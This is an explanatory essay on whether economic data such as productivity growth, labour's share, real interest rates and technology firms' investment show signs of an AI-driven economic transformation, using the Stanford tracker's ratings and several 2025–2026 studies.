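The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, also called the Transformation Tracker, revives three of the tests with current data: productivity growth, the capital share and information capital's share. It drops the elasticity test because nobody can produce timely and consistent estimates. It also leaves out unrecorded productivity, which no source measures regularly, but the lab plans to add its own measure.

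The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it thinks the ratio could fall where Nordhaus expected a rise. Suppose an economy has 100 machines and produces 100 units. Later it has 200 machines, each four times as good, and produces 700 units. The ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.29 if economists count machines, but risen to 1.14 if they count each new machine as four old ones. Nordhaus corrects for quality and the lab is thinking of output per unit of capital, so both can be right, but the ratio is no help as a test when its direction depends on how capital is measured.

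The lab adds growth in total output, the real interest rate, energy use and electricity generation. It also adds the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital across the whole supply chain. The price of a phone, for example, includes wages for the phone company's staff, workers at the chip factory and the miners who dug up the metals. If the owners' share reached 100%, machines would be making both the product and the machines that make it, without any paid human work.

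To rate an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates thousands of paths the indicator might have taken after 2019 if it had stayed around its 2010 level with its usual ups and downs. The indicator's average over the latest year counts as strong evidence of transformation if it is higher than at least 95% of the simulated values, and as mild evidence if it is between the 80th and 95th percentiles. An average at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything else as neutral.

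| Indicator | Rating, 1 July 2026 | What the lab saw |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | Around its historical average |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | No break |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild | High, but not clearly outside its past range |
| Capital share | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | Flat or falling slightly |
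| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest industry | Neutral | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Back at the level of the early 2000s |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild | Rising since the pandemic |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong | Old upward trend continues |
| Growth in energy use | Neutral | Around its historical average |
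| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Slightly above its historical average |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. If nothing had changed since 2010, about a fifth of the 12 ratings, or two or three, would still be mild or strong by chance. Six ratings are mild or strong and none is contradictory, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the results.

Old trends are a more likely one. Suppose capital's share stood at 40% in 2010 and has risen by 0.2 points every year since the 1990s, and that its usual ups and downs rarely exceed two points. By 2026 it stands at 43.2%, which is 3.2 points above the 2010 level. The rating is therefore strong, although the share has only continued the trend it was following before ChatGPT. Compared with that trend extended to 2026, the rating would be neutral.

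The lab deliberately chose this rule because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. That is defensible, since capital's share also rises slowly in the early decades of Nordhaus's simulation. But it means that a "strong" rating is little evidence about recent AI, and the comments on both strong ratings note that an old trend continues. Figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) fit this reading for software and research. Intellectual property accounted for 1.4 percentage points of the 3.0% growth in business capital in 2019, and 1.6 points of the 2.7% growth in 2024, so much of the shift happened before the AI boom began. The tracker would be more informative if it also rated each indicator against a projection of its earlier trend.

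The indicators that a singularity would have to move, such as output growth and productivity growth, are all rated neutral. Only the real interest rate's rating has changed since an earlier edition, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published as Takeoff Tracker. It went from neutral to mild, but the lab's comment on it stayed the same.

### Is productivity growing faster?

American output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but by only 2.1% over the full year. The yearly figure is the better guide. A year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported an annual rate of 4.9% for a single quarter, while growth over the year was 1.9%.

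Growth has nonetheless been faster than in the 2010s. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares three periods.

| Average growth per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–22 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Total factor productivity, adjusted for utilisation | 2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

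Utilisation means how hard firms work the people and machines they already have. If a restaurant's waiters stand idle for half the evening and then business picks up, each serves more meals an hour without any new technology. Li subtracts this effect, along with the effects of more equipment and more skilled workers. More equipment and higher utilisation together contributed 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5%. Better technology might explain what is left after all three effects are subtracted, but that part has barely risen since before 2023.

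Productivity growth has disappeared over the past year. Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that utilisation-adjusted total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% in the four quarters to early 2026. A later update to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* shows a fall of 0.42% in the four quarters to mid-2026.

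This series is noisy. Its annualised quarterly rate fell from +2.35% to −2.19% in less than a year, and technology does not get worse that fast. The update also predates an upward revision to second-quarter growth in output per hour, from 1.4% to 2.1%. If nothing else changed, that would raise the four-quarter figure only to about −0.2%. So the series shows no sign of a technology boom, but it can't rule out a gain of a few tenths of a point.

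Luck thinks the faster growth in output per hour is mostly an after-effect of the pandemic. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus shrink. Hours have therefore grown slowly while output has grown as before, which raises output per hour. He finds that labour input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19, while output growth has hardly changed. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% a year to 5%. He sees a closer match in the recovery after 2009, when productivity jumped because firms had cut jobs.

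He also compared industries and found that none of six measures of AI exposure predicted which ones had cut hours since 2022 or where productivity had accelerated. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept did predict the cuts in hours.

This is good evidence about the early years of generative AI, but the detailed industry data stop in 2024, before AI agents were very useful. Slow growth in hours may also come partly from a shortage of workers. Li points out that unemployment stayed near 4.1% while monthly job growth shrank, which suggests that the supply of workers slowed along with demand. Firms can let go of surplus workers only once, so if output per hour is still growing by well over 2% a year in 2028, Luck's explanation will no longer be enough.

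Economists who see AI's effect in the productivity figures can point to the information sector, which uses AI most. According to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Yet Li finds that, of the four industries that have adopted AI most, only professional services contributed noticeably more to national productivity growth than before the pandemic. Both findings can be true, because a small industry can improve quickly without raising national productivity much.

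It is easier to judge how much AI could have added to productivity growth from how people use it. If workers had turned all the time they say AI saves them, 2.1% of working hours, into extra output, it would have added just under 0.6 percentage points a year since ChatGPT's release. The true contribution is probably much smaller, because not all of that time goes into more work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that the effect has been small so far and that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread.

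Luck reports that the Congressional Budget Office added an AI productivity gain to its forecasts for the first time in February 2026. He estimates that if the recent productivity gains prove temporary, the American government might have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than it expects.

### The record low in labour's share

Labour's share of output was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, would ordinarily take a falling labour share as the surest sign that AI agents were replacing workers. But in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), he argues that the official series is misleading because it counts as output taxes such as customs duties, which go to neither workers nor owners.

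Suppose a firm's output is worth $100, of which $60 goes to workers, $35 to owners and $5 to the government in duties. Labour's share is 60%. If the government raises the duties by $3 and the firm passes them on in its prices, its output is worth $103 and its workers still get $60, so the official share falls to 58.3%. When duties are excluded from output, labour's share is 63.2% both before and after the increase.

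Once Prakken removes these taxes, labour's share falls from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022 but doesn't fall after ChatGPT's release. His series ends in early 2026, so it can't show whether the latest record low has the same cause. It does show that most of the long decline happened before the current kind of AI existed.

### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have money at stake, so the prices they pay may reveal what they expect. The standard starting point is a formula for the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation:

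r = impatience + risk aversion × expected growth

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it later. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1 and people expect their consumption to grow by 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If they expect 10% growth, the rate is 11%, because people who expect to be much richer soon would rather borrow than save, so lenders can charge more.

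Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this argument to check whether investors expect transformative AI. The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly wrong. Their academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), covers both good and bad outcomes. People who expected AI to kill them would also have little reason to save, so that fear should raise rates too.

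Low interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of a boom, but much weaker evidence that they dismiss the possibility. Suppose growth might stay at 2% for ten years and then jump to 10% for the next 20. With the numbers above, a promise to pay $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 today if investors are sure that growth will stay at 2%, which means an interest rate of 3.0%. If they are sure of the boom, it is worth about $8, which means a rate of 8.3%. If they give the boom a one-in-five chance, it is worth about $34, which means a rate of 3.6%, only 0.6 percentage points higher than if they had ruled the boom out.

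Economists also disagree about the direction of the effect. The formula uses growth in investors' own consumption, which can differ from GDP growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs would want to save more, which pushes rates down. An abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In that model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

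The Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect of growth on saving depends on the kind of growth people expect. People who expect to have more of the same goods will save less. But if they expect AI to produce something they can't buy today, such as a cure for dementia, they may want to save more.

Nordhaus expected real interest rates to fall to zero as growth accelerated. This seems inconsistent with his own equations, in which each unit of capital produces more every year and so should earn investors more. In Maresca's model (*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, 2025), the households that are wealthiest when AI arrives get control of most of the automated labour, and rates instead rise substantially before its arrival.

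Evidence so far gives the simple formula little support. A study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) found that long-term American bond yields typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Under the formula, that would mean investors became less hopeful about growth, or less afraid of disaster, when better models came out. It could also mean that the new models were less impressive than investors had expected.

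Ordinary causes can also move interest rates. Li reports that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate to about 4.25% by mid-2027, with inflation at 3.7% in July. That could explain the tracker's mild rating even if investors did not expect a singularity.

### What the technology firms' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, look at investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

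| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment, billions of dollars | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

Spending on this scale could bankrupt these firms unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise about 2.7-fold for the spending to break even. In their model, the amount of capital a firm wants rises in proportion to its productivity.

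Spending rises much more than that because firms are catching up. A firm with 100 servers might replace 20 a year. If it decides it needs 270 within two years, it has to buy 105 in the first year and 122 in the second, five or six times its usual number.

One such jump would add about five percentage points to American GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter allow for two further jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance. The total gain in their most extreme scenario, which they call a singularity, is 58 points in the abstract and about 40 in the introduction. Over four years, that would mean 9% to 12% of extra growth a year.

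The lower end of this range has better support than the upper end. Firms have already spent or announced most of the money behind the first jump, although no firm has given formal guidance for 2027. The later jumps depend on the 50% chance, which represents maximum uncertainty rather than a measurement.

Even the first jump shows only what the firms believe. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies' investment peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP, and many later went bankrupt because they had built far more capacity than customers would pay for. The five firms spent 1.2% of GDP in 2025 and are forecast to spend 2.4% in 2026, though these totals include spending abroad. Each firm may also be investing because it fears falling behind the others, which can be sensible for each firm even if together they build too much. Some of the money also pays for higher prices. Memory chip prices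 have risen several times faster than prices in general, although Wachter and Wachter treat inflation as too small to matter.

Interest rates are also a weaker signal in their model. Long-term growth averages about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because people facing an uncertain future also want safe savings.

Share prices are also hard to interpret. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, suggests that people buy AI shares partly as insurance against losing their income to AI. In his model, which AI agents worked out from his outline, a 1% yearly chance of a singularity makes AI shares roughly twice as expensive as other shares, relative to their dividends. High prices for AI shares therefore don't mean that most investors expect a singularity.

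### An order for reading the indicators

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, arranges the public data in the order in which a general-purpose technology usually affects an economy. The technology first gets better and cheaper, then investment and adoption follow, and then productivity and jobs are affected. The table uses the same order.

| Stage | What to look at | Late 2026 | What would mark the next step |
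|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and cost | Length of tasks AI can finish, cost of a finished task | Improving fast | AI completes whole workflows without supervision |
| Investment | Data centres, computers, chip production | Booming | Spending levels off while the firms' AI revenue keeps rising |
| Adoption | Share of working hours with AI, not number of users | About 5% | 10% or more well before 2030 |
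| Productivity by industry | Gap between industries that use AI a lot and those that don't | Little changed | The gap widens for several years |
| Whole economy | Output, adjusted productivity, labour's share without indirect taxes | Within past ranges | Several of them leave those ranges together |

Soto and colleagues place the economy in a "buildout phase" and find no broad displacement of workers. An early stage can move without a later one, as the telecommunications boom showed, so progress at the top of the table is weak evidence of change at the bottom. A change at the bottom with no change above it is unlikely to come from AI, for example if output per hour jumped while workers used AI no more than before.

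The order is less reliable if AI first speeds up its own development, because the upper stages could then change faster than any official statistics would show. Interest rates and share prices don't fit into the table because expectations can move them at any stage.

### False alarms

Some apparent changes in productivity growth will come from revisions to the data. In spring 2026, Fleming's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* reported that output per hour had risen by 2.9% over the year to the first quarter. By autumn, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a lower figure. The same release raised the estimates of growth to 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, according to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* ("Wage-related inflation pressure is easing in the USA"). On the revised figures,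 growth has slowed since 2024, while AI has improved enormously. A year of data is too little to establish either a revival or a lasting slowdown.

Economic indicators can also take years to show a real change. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a period of high growth. At the end of 2025, the chance was 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on total factor productivity. The model's results were also inconclusive when the bank's economists used only data up to 1997, although the computer boom was already under way. Mixed results would therefore be expected at the start of a boom, but most periods without a boom produce them too.

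Business cycles cause another kind of error. Firms cut hours faster than output in a recession, so output per hour can jump during the recovery. If the United States had a recession in 2027 and productivity grew by 4% the year after, many people would credit AI. A better test would be whether productivity growth held up once hours were growing again.

Investment in AI raises GDP whether or not the AI proves useful, so the boom is easy to mistake for its payoff. When a firm builds a $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of imported chips, GDP rises by $4 billion, even if no customer ever uses it. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP over the year to the end of 2025. Such spending adds to growth only while it is rising. If the five firms spent $755 billion again in 2027, the contribution to growth would be roughly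 zero, and if they spent half as much, it would be negative. A payoff would appear in the output of the banks, hospitals and builders that use the data centres.

Any one indicator can move for reasons unrelated to AI. Customs duties lower the measured labour share, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates to fight inflation, and a cold winter raises electricity generation. These causes rarely push all the indicators the same way. Customs duties don't speed up growth, and interest rates usually fall in the recessions that come before a jump in productivity. If growth stayed above 5% for two years with hours steady, industries that use AI grew much faster than the others, and labour's share fell by a percentage point or more a year without any change in taxes, none of these causes would explain all of that.
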